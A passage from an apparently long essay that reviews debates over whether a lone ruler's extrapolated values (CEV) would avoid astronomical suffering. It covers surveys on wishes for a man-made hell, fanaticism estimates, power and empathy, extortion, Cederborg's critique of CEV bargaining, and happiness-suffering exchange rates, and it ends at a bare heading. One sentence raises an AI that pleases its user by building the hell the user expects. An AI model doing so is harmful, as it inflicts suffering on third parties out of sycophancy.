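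Still, most people who brood over a cheat don't go on punishing him forever. Sotala's example requires a rare kind of ruler, whose obsession with one person outlasts total victory over him and crowds out everything else the ruler wants. Sotala grants that such a person probably couldn't give in to the compulsion while climbing to power, but thinks he could once he felt secure. Sotala mentions that Stalin and the Kims of North Korea became more brutal as the checks on them disappeared, though their brutality may have had causes other than a compulsion, such as fear of rivals. Habryka doubts that anyone would endorse such a loop on reflection.

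Sotala also imagines a person who makes a trillion copies of Bob suffer because it would be the most cartoonishly evil thing anyone could do. Some people already post flashing images on epilepsy forums to cause seizures, apparently because they find it funny. Sotala's joke depends on the number of victims being absurdly large. Yet a trillion is only one ten-trillionth of the minds that a single star might support. For the suffering to rival everything else in the universe, the person would have to make far more copies than the joke needs.

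### Cruelty as an art

Another commenter set Bob aside and described people who enjoy torture itself. The commenter wrote that such people would find "beauty, depth, and richness" in it, explore new shades of cruelty, and perhaps even invent new kinds of goodness in order to destroy them. They would also want the people they love to enjoy it. Habryka doesn't expect future people to be satisfied with the art that already exists on Earth, and the commenter saw no reason why a settled taste for torture would grow less than a taste for art.

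This is a stronger argument than Sotala's because it needs only one unusual feature, a love of cruelty. The person otherwise behaves as most people do with things they love, getting bored with repetition and wanting his friends to share them. A ruler who only wants to enjoy cruelty himself would still run out of time, as the 365 million victims show. The number of victims becomes astronomical if he thinks a universe with more cruelty in it is better, even where he never sees it. Some people feel this way about art, and are glad that there are great paintings in cities they will never visit.

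Habryka responds that a taste for others' suffering is extremely rare, even among powerful people in authoritarian states, so he put the chance that Putin has it at only about 3%. He says that when he traces stories of such people to their origins, they almost always turn out to be propaganda. Nobody has good data to check his estimate against. The laboratory studies found people who will work to cause a stranger mild discomfort, but they can't show how many would want a world full of torture.

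One commenter thought the other critics were repeating atrocity propaganda, but still named Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, as a man whose extrapolated values might well be bad. Beria oversaw torture, sexually assaulted many women, and was one of the most powerful men in the Soviet Union for about 15 years. His career suggests that an extremely cruel person can do demanding work.

Cruelty doesn't necessarily help people gain power. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* argued that it is willingness to hurt others, rather than a desire to, that helps. Baseball players have to run, but someone who loves running above all will probably choose another sport. Similarly, a sadist might waste effort on hurting people when there was nothing to gain, and get a bad reputation. The commenter agreed that sadists might seek powerful positions for the opportunities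 to be cruel, which would make them more common among rulers.

### People who think others deserve hell

Thane Ruthenis, another of Habryka's critics, was more worried about religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka expects that a zealot who learned every fact would give up his false beliefs and stop wanting hell. Ruthenis replied that the wish may no longer depend on the belief. Somebody may first want a hell because he believes God wants one, and later come to see it as part of a just world. If he then stops believing in God, he may conclude that people will have to build hell themselves.

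Wanting wrongdoers to suffer is common. Althaus and colleagues cite research showing that most people hold at least partly retributive views of punishment, meaning they think wrongdoers' suffering is good in itself and not only a way to prevent crime. Their example is the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who is known for his compassionate view of human nature but opens a book with his fantasy of Hitler in endless agony. People usually want to punish only a few serious wrongdoers, and not forever.

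To find out how many people go further, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and analysed the answers of the 1,084 who met their criteria for inclusion. They counted people as worrying only if they gave three answers that fitted together:

- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- When asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, they chose "Forever".
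- They said that at least 1% of people deserve this.

In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents gave all three answers, compared with 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the first statement was about what respondents would do themselves if they could create such a system, the figures were slightly lower, at 7–11% in the first three countries and 16–23% in the other three. A quarter of respondents thought that at least 7% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and 1% of humanity is about 80 million people.

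These figures are alarming, but they are weak evidence of what anyone would do. Agreeing took no effort, and somebody who ticks "Forever" while thinking of Hitler doesn't have to watch anyone suffer. People paid to fill in online surveys also often click through them quickly. Many respondents contradicted themselves, so Althaus and colleagues required several matching answers. They excluded almost two thirds of those they surveyed. With about 180 people per country on average, a result of 12% could easily be five points too high or too low.

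The answers do support Ruthenis on one point. Support for creating hell was no lower in Britain than in the United States, and was high in China, although most people in the British and Chinese samples were atheists or agnostics. People can evidently like the idea of hell without believing in a God who runs it. Wanting hell also correlated only weakly with sadism (0.25), so most supporters are probably not sadists. If even a tenth of them meant what they said, the attitude would be at least as common as sadism that outweighs empathy, which the commenter quoted earlier put at about 1%.

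Religious belief may even restrain some people. Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God. Althaus and colleagues expect most believers to regard a man-made hell as blasphemy, and they know of no serious theologian who has recommended one. They worry more about unusual believers who try to make scripture come true, or an AI that tries to please its user by building the afterlife they expect. A commenter on Habryka's essay added that a ruler with unlimited power might decide that he himself is God and therefore entitled to judge.

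A belief in deserved punishment gives a ruler a reason to punish wrongdoers, but no reason to create any. If he designed new people who never did wrong, he would have no one to punish except people who were already alive when he came to power. But he might want people to be free to choose, and some would choose to do wrong. If he thought 1% of the minds around a star deserved hell, he would have 10²³ victims there.

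Because the punishment never ends, the number of people being punished can grow even if the living population doesn't. Suppose people still died and had children, and the ruler sent 1% of each generation to hell. After 100 generations, hell would contain as many people as a whole generation.

### The dispute over counting fanatics

The number of victims also depends on who counts as a wrongdoer, and fanatics tend to include anyone who disagrees with them. Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by its absolute certainty, its division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and its willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They also describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by demanding harsher punishments for more people. A ruler caught up in such a spiral might keep finding new enemies to punish indefinitely.

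*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Its table counts deaths, however, and wanting people dead is different from wanting them to suffer. A ruler who thought a group should not exist would have no reason to fill galaxies with its members. Ruthenis suspects that some people who hate a group would rather it existed in pain than not at all, but we can't tell how many from a death toll. A commenter on the paper also objected that people who aren't fanatics commit mass killings too, and pointed to the 500,000 to 1 million people killed in Indonesia in 1965–66 with encouragement from Western governments.

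Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, are ideological fanatics. They reach this total by adding rough figures for four groups and allowing for overlap:

| Group | Estimated number of fanatics |
|---|---|
| Christian fundamentalists | 200–250 million |
| Radical Muslims | About 400 million |
| Extreme ethno-nationalists | 50–400 million |
| Radical communists and others on the far left | 5–50 million |

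Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls. One estimate, based on a survey of 19 African countries, is that about 15% of Africa's 700 million Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity is sometimes or often justified. In another survey, about 20% of American adults agreed that God has called Christians to exercise dominion over all areas of American society, though that statement doesn't mention violence.

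Habryka was scathing about this estimate. He pointed out that Althaus and colleagues describe a fanatic as someone who has no doubts and can't be reformed, but then count hundreds of millions of people based on much milder opinions. He argued that most people who behave fanatically do so because those around them do, and calm down when their surroundings change. He thought the estimate was at least a thousand times too high, which would leave at most a million people who really fit the description.

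One defender thought perhaps a quarter of the 200–250 million Christians might fit even the strict definition. Another replied that Althaus and colleagues call fanaticism a matter of degree, say that many fanatics can reform, and openly use support for violence as a rough proxy for the strict definition. This defender also asked which of Althaus and colleagues' conclusions depend on that definition. Hundreds of millions of people who approve of religious violence make war more likely, even if most of them could change their minds.

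That answer works well for war but less well for Habryka's ruler. If people approve of violence mainly because their neighbours do, we can learn little from the poll figures about what a person would want with unlimited power and no neighbours to please. Habryka's criticism of the count therefore seems right for his question. It doesn't affect the survey about hell, in which people said directly what they wanted to happen to others.

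### Enjoying other people's fear

Ruthenis also thinks many people enjoy power for its own sake, and that terrorising people gives them a thrill that admiration can't. Another commenter knew several such people, many of them scholarship winners chosen through interviews that selected for "leadership potential". They relished crushing other people's wills and boasted of being "cold-blooded killers" in business and amateur sport. Presumably they would be horrified by real killing, but the enjoyment of power over others is common enough that most people have met someone who has it.

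Even kind people may want others to suffer. One commenter joked that people who love helping might prefer a world full of suffering people to help. A ruler who enjoyed being a saviour could keep causing disasters so that he could rescue people, without ever thinking of himself as cruel.

Habryka answered that such a ruler would want some people to terrorise, but not trillions. This is plausible, since one tyrant can enjoy terrorising only so many people. Ruthenis replied that a selfish ruler's wish for happy people may be just as limited. Such a ruler might not create a great civilisation at all. He could store most of the universe's resources to prolong his own life and keep a small court where everybody lives and dies at his whim. Both the suffering and the happiness would then be tiny by cosmic standards, and the suffering might outweigh the happiness.

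This is the hardest reply for Habryka to dismiss as being about a rare kind of mind, because it requires only selfishness and a liking for power. He answered that almost everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, and that this alone would eventually fill the cosmos. Many dictators have wanted heirs, but children raised at a dictator's court might learn to want frightened subjects of their own, and the terror would then spread with the family.

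## Whether concern survives reflection, power and competition

The evidence on callousness and cruelty describes people as they are now, but Habryka's ruler might spend centuries thinking about what he wants. In that time, a concern for suffering that is strong enough today could fade, or give way under pressure from rivals. Cruelty could fade too, and Habryka expects it to.

### What reflection might remove

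Some cruelty rests on false beliefs, such as the belief that God wants sinners to burn. In the comments on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that hardly anyone with an intact mind would choose to keep a false belief that mattered to the future, because true beliefs are so useful and people know it. He wonders whether someone could run a survey to check, and says his case would be harder to make if many people wanted to keep their false beliefs.

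Other cruelty is compulsive. Sotala imagines a ruler who, in a rage, keeps making new copies of Bob. Habryka doubts that anyone would endorse such a loop on reflection, and doesn't imagine an AI that grants every outburst literally, like an evil genie.

Sotala agreed that some people would be glad to lose their hatred, and thought something like therapy could help them. But another kind of person, who hates Bob and wants him to suffer, would realise that Bob would suffer less if the hatred went away. He would count this as a reason to keep hating Bob, and would arrange his reflection so that it couldn't change his mind.

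Sotala's point applies to more than hatred. People have to judge any change to their values by the values they already have. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them happier but indifferent to their children, and a committed sadist might, for much the same reason, refuse one that made him kind.

This partly supports Habryka's argument, because a ruler who cared about suffering would have a reason to protect that concern as well. But the reason is only as strong as the concern. A ruler would fiercely guard his love for his daughter, but if he would give up only 0.00001 units of output to prevent a unit of suffering, he might hardly notice if he stopped caring about suffering.

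In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus makes a distinction like Sotala's. Some people with sadistic or callous traits dislike their urges and would change them if they could, but others endorse them and see empathy as weakness. Althaus also worries about fanatics, whose ideologies treat doubt as evil. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a Khmer Rouge slogan about the movement's leadership, which it called Angkar: "Angkar is an organization that cannot make mistakes". Althaus finds it plausible that some fanatics would see giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would instead use AI to make the world match those beliefs.

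Reflection could also weaken kindness. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they each walk 100 miles, they could end up very far apart. People today may agree as much as they do because they have done so little moral thinking.

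Some of the agreement may also come from social pressure. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If kindness depends on pressure in the same way, a ruler whom nobody can pressure might gradually lose it. Crockett's experiment suggests that kindness isn't so fragile, because people gave up money to spare a stranger pain even though their choices were secret. But those people still lived in a society that expects kindness, and an all-powerful ruler wouldn't.

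One of Habryka's commenters hoped that most people would come to care about more kinds of beings once they faced no scarcity or competition, but didn't expect this of a psychopath. Knowing exactly how much his workers suffer gives a ruler no reason to help them unless he already cares about their suffering. Reflection could therefore extend concern from humans to animals or software, but it is much less likely to create concern where there was none.

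### Predicting an undefined process

All these predictions assume that we know roughly what extrapolating someone's values would involve. The commenter who had worked on proposals for this thought they all amounted to running a simulation for a long time. The simulated person might go mad, or something other than that person might end up in control. For humanity as a whole, one suggestion is to copy 10,000 philosophers into a computer and let them deliberate until they agree. Another is to use neuroscience to learn how people make decisions, and extrapolate from that. There is no obvious reason why the two methods should give the same answer.

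Any procedure for reflection requires choices that facts alone can't settle. Forethought lists some of them, including how to resolve conflicts between a person's wishes, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple principles, and how far to let people's views move from where they started. Suppose a ruler loves hunting but dislikes seeing animals in pain. A procedure that gives most weight to his strongest feelings might preserve hunting for ever, while one that gives most weight to general principles might extend his dislike of pain to all animals and end hunting.

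If moral facts exist, they might bring people's answers closer together, but Forethought doubts that everyone would act on them. Someone who suspects that the truth would require large sacrifices can avoid learning it, as people do when they don't want to hear how much they ought to give to charity.

Habryka replied that a bad procedure is no reason to expect Putin's extrapolated values to be worse than anyone else's. This is a fair answer to someone who would trust a different ruler with the same procedure. It is weaker when the alternative is an empty future, because a procedure that drives people mad could produce something worse than nothing no matter who goes through it. It is also hard to see how anyone could be more than 90% confident about the result of a process nobody has specified.

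### Rulers who never reflect

Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI safety, fears that Putin wouldn't go through any such process. He suggests, without holding a strong view, that Putin would be very unlikely to reconsider anything crucial even with an obedient superintelligence. People don't like changing their minds, and they might ignore an AI whose advice sounded weird, contradicted their convictions or implied that they were bad. Stein-Perlman adds that Putin might not even send out probes to settle other stars, which would leave most of the universe empty.

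Habryka expects anyone with centuries ahead of him to choose to become more intelligent. He points out that Putin understands the strategic value of intelligence and information and could improve himself as slowly as he liked. Habryka doubts that Putin would ever want to be less intelligent than he was the day before, so each improvement would be permanent, and staying the same for centuries would take effort.

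A long future supports Habryka's argument only if the ruler doesn't permanently fix his values before seriously examining them. If there were only a 0.1% chance each year that he would start to examine them, the chance that he would have done so within 5,000 years would be about 99.3%. But he could use his AI to fix his values first, perhaps because he didn't trust his future self or his heirs. If there were also a 1% chance of that each year, he would examine his values before fixing them only about one time in eleven.

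People could also become more intelligent without examining their values. One commenter could imagine Putin clearing plaque from his brain or taking drugs to think better, but didn't expect "a sudden flash of compassionate insight" to follow. Habryka replied that he was only claiming Putin would make himself much smarter.

This weakens Habryka's argument less than it seems to, because a ruler who never reflects keeps whatever concern he started with. If he already minds suffering wherever it occurs, his AI can avoid it. The danger is greater if he hates a large group of people, or if his concern doesn't extend to animals and software, since reflection was supposed to correct such faults.

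A ruler might also reflect only within limits. Forethought notes that politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. A ruler could choose his AI in the same way. Althaus cites a similar remark by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who imagined a believer building an AI to promote his religion rather than help him question it.

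Even an honest AI that knew what the ruler would believe after a million years of thought might fail to convince him. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Even if the ruler understood the conclusion, he might not want to act on it. Similarly, people may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that after years of ethical reflection they would give the money to strangers.

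### What power does to sympathy

Power could change a ruler before he reflects. One of Habryka's commenters worried that methods turn into goals. A man who has to be ruthless for 20 years to stay in office may come to value ruthlessness for its own sake, and defend it once he no longer needs it. Habryka thinks ordinary reflection counteracts this, because people get bored, imagine how their lives could have gone differently, and try not to be ruled by accidents of their past.

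Psychologists have found some signs that power reduces sympathy. Van Kleef and colleagues (2008) had pairs of students tell each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Students with a stronger sense of power felt less distress and less compassion when they listened. The researchers measured this sense of power but didn't try to change it, so unsympathetic people may tend to feel powerful.

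Galinsky and colleagues (2006) tried to make some people feel powerful by asking them to remember having power over someone. They asked others to remember someone having power over them. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. Of those who remembered having power, 33% drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to other people, compared with 12% of the other group. Those who remembered having power may have been less inclined to see things from someone else's position, but this doesn't show that they cared less.

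Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall (2009) found evidence to the contrary. In a series of experiments, people with more power judged others more accurately. One of the experiments also asked people to remember having or lacking power.

Later studies have cast doubt on similar claims about wealth. Piff and colleagues (2010) reported that lower-class people were more generous than higher-class people. Stamos and colleagues (2020) did not find this in two preregistered replications. In a Dutch field experiment, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) delivered envelopes containing money to the wrong homes, and rich households returned more of them than poor households did.

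Perhaps power mostly lets people act on what they already care about. Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001) found that people who tended to look after others behaved more responsibly when given cues of power, while people who kept track of what others owed them behaved more selfishly. That would fit Habryka's view of most rulers. But remembering an occasion when you were in charge is very different from ruling a country for decades, so none of these experiments is much of a guide to dictators.

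Wealth might make concern easier to act on, because people run out of things to buy for themselves. Forethought accepts that this should increase the share of resources people spend on others, but doubts the increase would be large. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. If that earns 5% a year, they could give away $800 billion a year without becoming poorer, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that. They may plan to give more later, and they still have rivals to keep up with. A ruler without rivals might be more generous, or might still want more resources for themselves.

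### Falling behind people who don't care

Most of Habryka's essay is about a ruler with no rivals. If there were several powers, those that cared about suffering might lose ground to those that didn't. Some writers on the long-term future call this the "upside-focused colonist curse". The argument goes like this:

1. Two groups want to settle as many stars as possible. Both value happiness, but only one of them also minds suffering.
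2. Expanding at full speed causes some suffering for every ten units of happiness it produces.
3. The concerned group counts this suffering as a loss, so it spends time and resources on reducing it, and may wonder whether to expand at all.
4. The unconcerned group has no reason to hesitate and sets off at once.
5. The unconcerned group therefore ends up with more stars.
6. If this keeps happening, the largest civilisations will be those with the least concern for suffering.

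The same thing could happen within a single civilisation. Concerned people might join an expansion project and argue for caution, but the project would go faster without them. Its leaders would push them out, or they would learn to stop objecting.

One reply is that the concerned group could expand first and deal with suffering later. In the earlier example of a doubling economy, a ruler who used the painful method until the last four cycles still avoided about 94% of the suffering. Defenders of the argument answer that some precautions can't wait. Programs running the expansion might suffer. Two civilisations that want to avoid a terrible war may need to prepare before they meet. A group that cares about suffering also has more to lose if an enemy or an error reverses its values, so it has more reason to stop and protect them.

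How much the concerned group loses by taking precautions depends on where its rivals start. Suppose two civilisations a billion light years apart expand towards each other at almost the speed of light, and one delays its departure by 1,000 years to take precautions. It gets about 500 light years less far before they meet, which is a millionth of the distance it would otherwise have covered. But if both groups start from Earth and travel equally fast, the one that leaves a year earlier reaches every star a year earlier and could claim them all.

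Economic growth compounds small differences, but only up to a limit. About 80 doublings would take humanity from its present energy use to the output of all the stars in the Milky Way. A group that gave up 1% of its output at each doubling to avoid suffering would end up about 45% as large as a rival that gave up nothing. If it gave up only a millionth each time, it would be smaller by less than one part in 10,000. As with a lone ruler, the result depends mostly on how much less the painless methods produce.

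Concern might also come with traits that help a group grow. One reader pointed out that religious people seem to have more children than other people, even though they put a lot of effort into worship, which does nothing directly for their survival. Forethought suggests that people who care about future generations will save more, so their share of the world's wealth will rise. They may also have more children. But Forethought notes that patient people can be patient for selfish or misguided reasons, and that someone may decide the future before saving makes much difference.

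The reader also asked why competition hadn't already eliminated concern for suffering. The reply drew on the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time" in which people in rich countries can survive with almost any values. This explains why selection is weak now, but humans evolved their sympathies when life was much harder. Presumably people who looked after each other did better than those who didn't. That is encouraging for concern within a group, but less so for concern about workers who can't help in return.

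The historical evidence on whether cruelty helps in competition is mixed. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* observes that Nazi Germany drove out Jewish scientists who then helped its enemies defeat it. The Nazis and imperial Japan also carried out agonising and lethal experiments on prisoners, but gained no large advantage from them. A regime willing to hurt digital minds, however, might get more work out of them.

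Habryka expects any competition between AIs to be short. He thinks they would all prefer to stop racing and reflect on their values together, and would be much better than humans at reaching an agreement. The commenter he was answering replied that cleverness doesn't guarantee cooperation. In game theory, the best strategy depends on who else is playing, and a few belligerent players can make it hard for the others to trust each other.

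If no agreement or conquest ended the competition, several powers might share the future permanently. Althaus and colleagues cite a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a 74% chance that there would be several powers rather than one after AI transforms the world. They warn that a fanatical regime could cause astronomical suffering even if it controlled only 1% of the reachable universe. Other powers might leave it alone, as other countries have left North Korea alone, because attacking would be too dangerous or because they respected its independence.

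### Trade and threats

Sharing the future would also allow people who care about suffering to offer others resources to avoid it. Althaus expects purely selfish people to be willing to make such trades. They could train AI with slightly less efficient methods that involved much less suffering, in exchange for resources from altruists.

Suppose that concerned people own 10% of all resources, everyone else is indifferent, and painless methods reduce output by 1%. Compensating everyone else would take 0.9% of total output, which is 9% of what the concerned people own. They could afford this, so a minority could prevent nearly all the suffering. If painless methods reduced output by 17%, as in one of the earlier examples, full compensation would take more than everything the concerned people own. People who want others to suffer would need more compensation than indifferent people, because they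 would lose something they value as well as some output.

Under a lone ruler, nobody else would have the resources to make such an offer. This is one reason Forethought thinks concentrated power makes a very good future less likely.

But the people who could pay to prevent suffering could also be extorted. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob didn't care about the animals either, she would have no reason to threaten them.

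Alice can demand more from Bob if he cares more about suffering. If he would give up 0.00001 units of goods to prevent a unit of suffering, she can get at most 10 units of goods by threatening to cause a million units of suffering. If he cares as much about a unit of suffering as about a unit of goods, she could get a million. Habryka's argument needs only a minuscule concern for suffering, which would give other people very little to exploit.

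Bob could refuse to give in to any threat. If Alice knew this, she would gain nothing by making one. But she might carry out a threat if she had committed to it before finding out, or if she wanted other people to take her next one seriously. The animals would then suffer even though neither Alice nor Bob wanted them to. Even if nobody ever carried out a threat, kind people could lose most of their resources to extortion, because they would be less willing to make threats of their own.

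Fanatics may be especially dangerous in such negotiations. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that their threats are more credible than other people's and their promises less so. If a fanatic thinks you are evil and deserve punishment, you may doubt that he will leave you alone after you give in. Bargaining is therefore more likely to fail, and threats are more likely to be carried out.

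Forethought isn't sure that all sides would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last. There is little public research on the problem, partly because writing about threats might prompt people to make them.

### Combining everyone's wishes

An AI that combined the wishes of all humanity could reward people for wanting to hurt others, even though it might seem safer than one that served a single ruler. Thomas Cederborg explained how in his 2023 post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, which prompted Yudkowsky's concession about the 1% who want a Hell.

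In the proposal Cederborg criticises, every person has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, where the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. They must act as if a lottery will settle the vote, although it won't. This rule stops a narrow majority from doing whatever it likes to everyone else, because the delegates must act as if even a small minority has some chance of winning.

The rule also gives fanatics bargaining power. Suppose a few people want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. Their delegates will vote for this unless they get a better offer. The other delegates believe there is a small chance that the fanatics' vote will win, and that outcome would be so terrible that they agree to a lesser punishment to avoid it. But the lesser punishment only has to be less bad than the worst thing a superintelligence could devise. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment,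 the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and tortures those minds for 10¹⁵ years.

A reader replied that this assumes there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone. If there is a limit, both punishments may be so close to it that avoiding the worse one isn't worth much. In the discussion under *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg agreed that this would change the result if the lesser punishment were already close to the worst possible. He doubted that it would be, and gave a milder example that doesn't depend on the answer. In it, a man named Steve wants everyone else to suffer but would give this up for extra resources, and the more hateful he is, the more resources he gets.

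Suppose Steve is one of 100 people, and the other 99 agree about what they want. They value control of the whole future at 1, and any share of it in proportion. In a lottery, Steve would have a 1% chance of winning.

| What Steve would do if he won | Value to the others if he won | Largest share they would give him to avoid the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything but hurt nobody | 0 | 1% |
| Hurt them moderately | −10 | 11% |
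| Hurt them badly | −50 | 51% |
| Hurt them terribly | −99 | 100% |

A merely selfish Steve can demand only his fair share, while the most hateful Steve can demand everything, like the 1% in Yudkowsky's example.

Cederborg also describes two animal rights activists, Todd and Jeff. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says he does too, but he really wants people to have the right morality. If they learned all the facts about farming, thought them over and still chose to eat meat, he would want to punish them. The two men are almost impossible to tell apart in ordinary political debate. In the parliament, Jeff would have far more influence than Todd, because he can offer to give up a threat. So even if compassion motivated most people in a movement, the vengeful ones could have most of its bargaining power.

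In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Cederborg argues that any AI whose purpose is to do what a group wants may adopt other people's wishes about you, and that as one person among billions you have almost no say in which ones. Under a lone ruler, everyone else would be in the same position.

He proposes that the AI ignore any wish about Steve unless it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve agrees to have it counted. The same rule would apply to everyone else in the group. The fanatics could then no longer threaten to hurt heretics, so the heretics would have no reason to offer them anything.

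The rule would need careful wording, because someone could still hurt Steve by creating and tormenting minds he cares about. Those minds wouldn't belong to the original group, so the rule might not protect them unless the wish to hurt them counted as a wish about Steve.

Cederborg argues that if every person had to prefer the AI's plan to having no AI at all, there could be no acceptable plan. Some fanatics would think it so wrong for a powerful AI to leave heretics unpunished that they would prefer to have no AI, while the heretics would reject any plan that punished them. To avoid this, the AI's designers would have to decide beforehand that some people's wishes don't count.

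## How much remaining suffering makes a future bad

A ruler with some concern for suffering might still allow some of it, because it was useful or because he wanted certain people to suffer. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka claims only that the good would outweigh this suffering, so his conclusion depends on how much good it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering.

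### Small shares and large totals

Writers on s-risks give the example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only one individual in ten billion is unhappy, but the unhappy ones outnumber all the humans who have ever lived (about 10¹¹) by roughly a hundred trillion to one. If a star can support 10²⁵ minds, this is like one miserable solar system among ten billion happy ones.

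One forum commenter made the same point about resources. If an intergalactic civilisation spent just 0.01% of its resources on simulations of nature or very realistic video games, and the creatures in them suffered, that would easily be more suffering than Earth has ever contained.

The claim that a ruler would steer the future away from suffering could mean that he would keep either the share of suffering or the total amount small. Habryka's arguments mostly support a small share. A small total is much harder to achieve. A ruler with 10³⁵ subjects would have to limit unhappiness to one subject in 10²⁴ to have no more unhappy subjects than the number of humans who have ever lived.

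### Exchange rates

People who weigh happiness against suffering need an exchange rate, the number of happy lives needed to outweigh one unhappy life of the same length and intensity. This is the rate used by whoever is judging the future, and it may be very different from the weight the ruler gives to suffering.

If a share *f* of all minds suffer and the rest are happy, the future is better than nothing when the exchange rate is below (1 − *f*)/*f*. The table applies this to the two examples above and to two rulers from earlier sections, one who spends a thousandth of his resources on victims and one who sends 1% of people to hell.

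| Share of minds that suffer | Future is worse than nothing if the exchange rate is above |
|---|---|
| One in ten billion | About 10 billion |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 1% | 99 |

These figures assume that every mind that isn't suffering is happy. The limits would be lower if most of the ruler's resources went to factories or to minds that feel nothing. In the case where 1% are suffering, the limit would fall from 99 to about 10 if only a tenth of the other 99% were happy.

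Utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total well-being in them, disagree about the rate. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) explains that traditional hedonistic utilitarians give equal amounts of pleasure and pain equal weight, while weak negative utilitarians count both but give pain more. A traditional utilitarian, with a rate of 1, would consider all four futures excellent. Someone with a rate of 500 would welcome the first three and reject the last.

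Other people think that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Vinding argues in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* that we should give priority to those who are, or will be, in extreme suffering. If the unhappy minds in the table are in agony, anyone who thinks agony can't be outweighed will reject all four futures, however small their share.

### One person tortured in a paradise

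One of Habryka's commenters replied that torturing even one person for eternity would be much worse than no future at all.

Habryka was surprised that a single tortured person could be enough to make a future bad. He assumed the commenter meant that one tortured person cancels out *N* people living happy and fulfilled lives, and said the question then becomes "how big N is". But the commenter confirmed that they would rather have no future than a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible, so for them no *N* is large enough.

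The commenter was less strict when the paradise would go to people who already exist. They would then accept some trade-off, because they thought the goals of existing people matter in a way that the goals of merely possible people don't. They also didn't want to decide for others. If everyone chose to risk being tortured for the sake of much more flourishing, without knowing who the victims would be, the commenter would accept the choice, especially if people could opt out.

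Habryka gave a different example to another commenter, who thought preventing eternal torture mattered more than creating any amount of good. He asked whether they would want a life that was "99.99999999% great" but included a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. That percentage leaves one part in ten billion for torture, the same share as in the example with 10³⁵ happy individuals. This share would be about a third of a second per century, which is about 300 times more torture than Habryka described.

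Most people would probably accept such a life. The commenter answered that this tells us about the ruler's future only if three things are true:

- Long torture is no worse than the same amount of torture split into separate tenths of a second.
- We can add up how good each moment of a life is without considering how the moments fit together.
- We can add up how good each person's life is in the same way.

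All three are doubtful. A tenth of a second is too short for despair, which may be much of what makes long torture so bad. The person in Habryka's example also gets 10,000 good years in return for the pain, whereas Bob gets nothing for his. A closer comparison would be a lottery in which you have one chance in ten billion of being Bob and otherwise live happily. People accept larger risks of a painful death whenever they drive, though that pain would not last forever.

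Habryka concedes that his essay won't reassure negative utilitarians, because almost any future under human control would look quite bad to them. He therefore addresses his argument to people who think happiness can outweigh torture.

### Problems with fixing a rate and with refusing to

The main argument against any fixed exchange rate is that a large enough number of mildly good lives could justify any amount of suffering. Compare two worlds, with invented numbers for how good each life is. In one, a billion people have wonderful lives worth 100 each, for a total of 100 billion. In the other, ten billion people live in constant agony, at −100 each, and two trillion have lives barely worth living, at 1 each. The second world's total is 1 trillion, so a traditional utilitarian has to prefer it. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering ten times as much weight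 doesn't avoid it, because ten times as many barely good lives would produce the same result.

Refusing to set a rate leads to other problems. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a response to an objection that compares a near-perfect paradise with a small hell. In one version of the comparison, only suffering counts, and it is added up across people. If 10³⁵ blissful people each stub a toe once, their total pain could exceed the agony of a thousand people in hell, so the paradise would be worse.

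Someone who thinks agony is especially bad can answer that no number of stubbed toes is as bad as torture. If that is right, then somewhere in a series of tiny steps from torture down to a stubbed toe, one person's pain must be worse than a slightly milder pain in any number of people. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could matter so much.

Each side also accuses the other of bias. Critics of suffering-focused views say that people can't imagine 10³⁵ happy lives and so give them too little weight. Defenders reply that evolution would have made us think life is worth living even if it weren't, since animals that gave up wouldn't have had descendants. In a forum discussion of s-risks, Christiano pointed out that evolution also gave us our horror of intense pain, so if an evolutionary origin discredits our wish to go on living, it should discredit that horror too.

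Another argument for giving suffering more weight is that satisfying a newly created preference may be worth nothing, while frustrating one is bad. For example, creating people who crave green cubes and giving them cubes doesn't obviously make the world better, but creating them and denying them the cubes does seem bad. If this is right, a ruler can't make up for harming his victims by creating contented people, and an empty future loses nothing except what people who already exist wanted from it.

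### Whether agony is cheaper to produce than happiness

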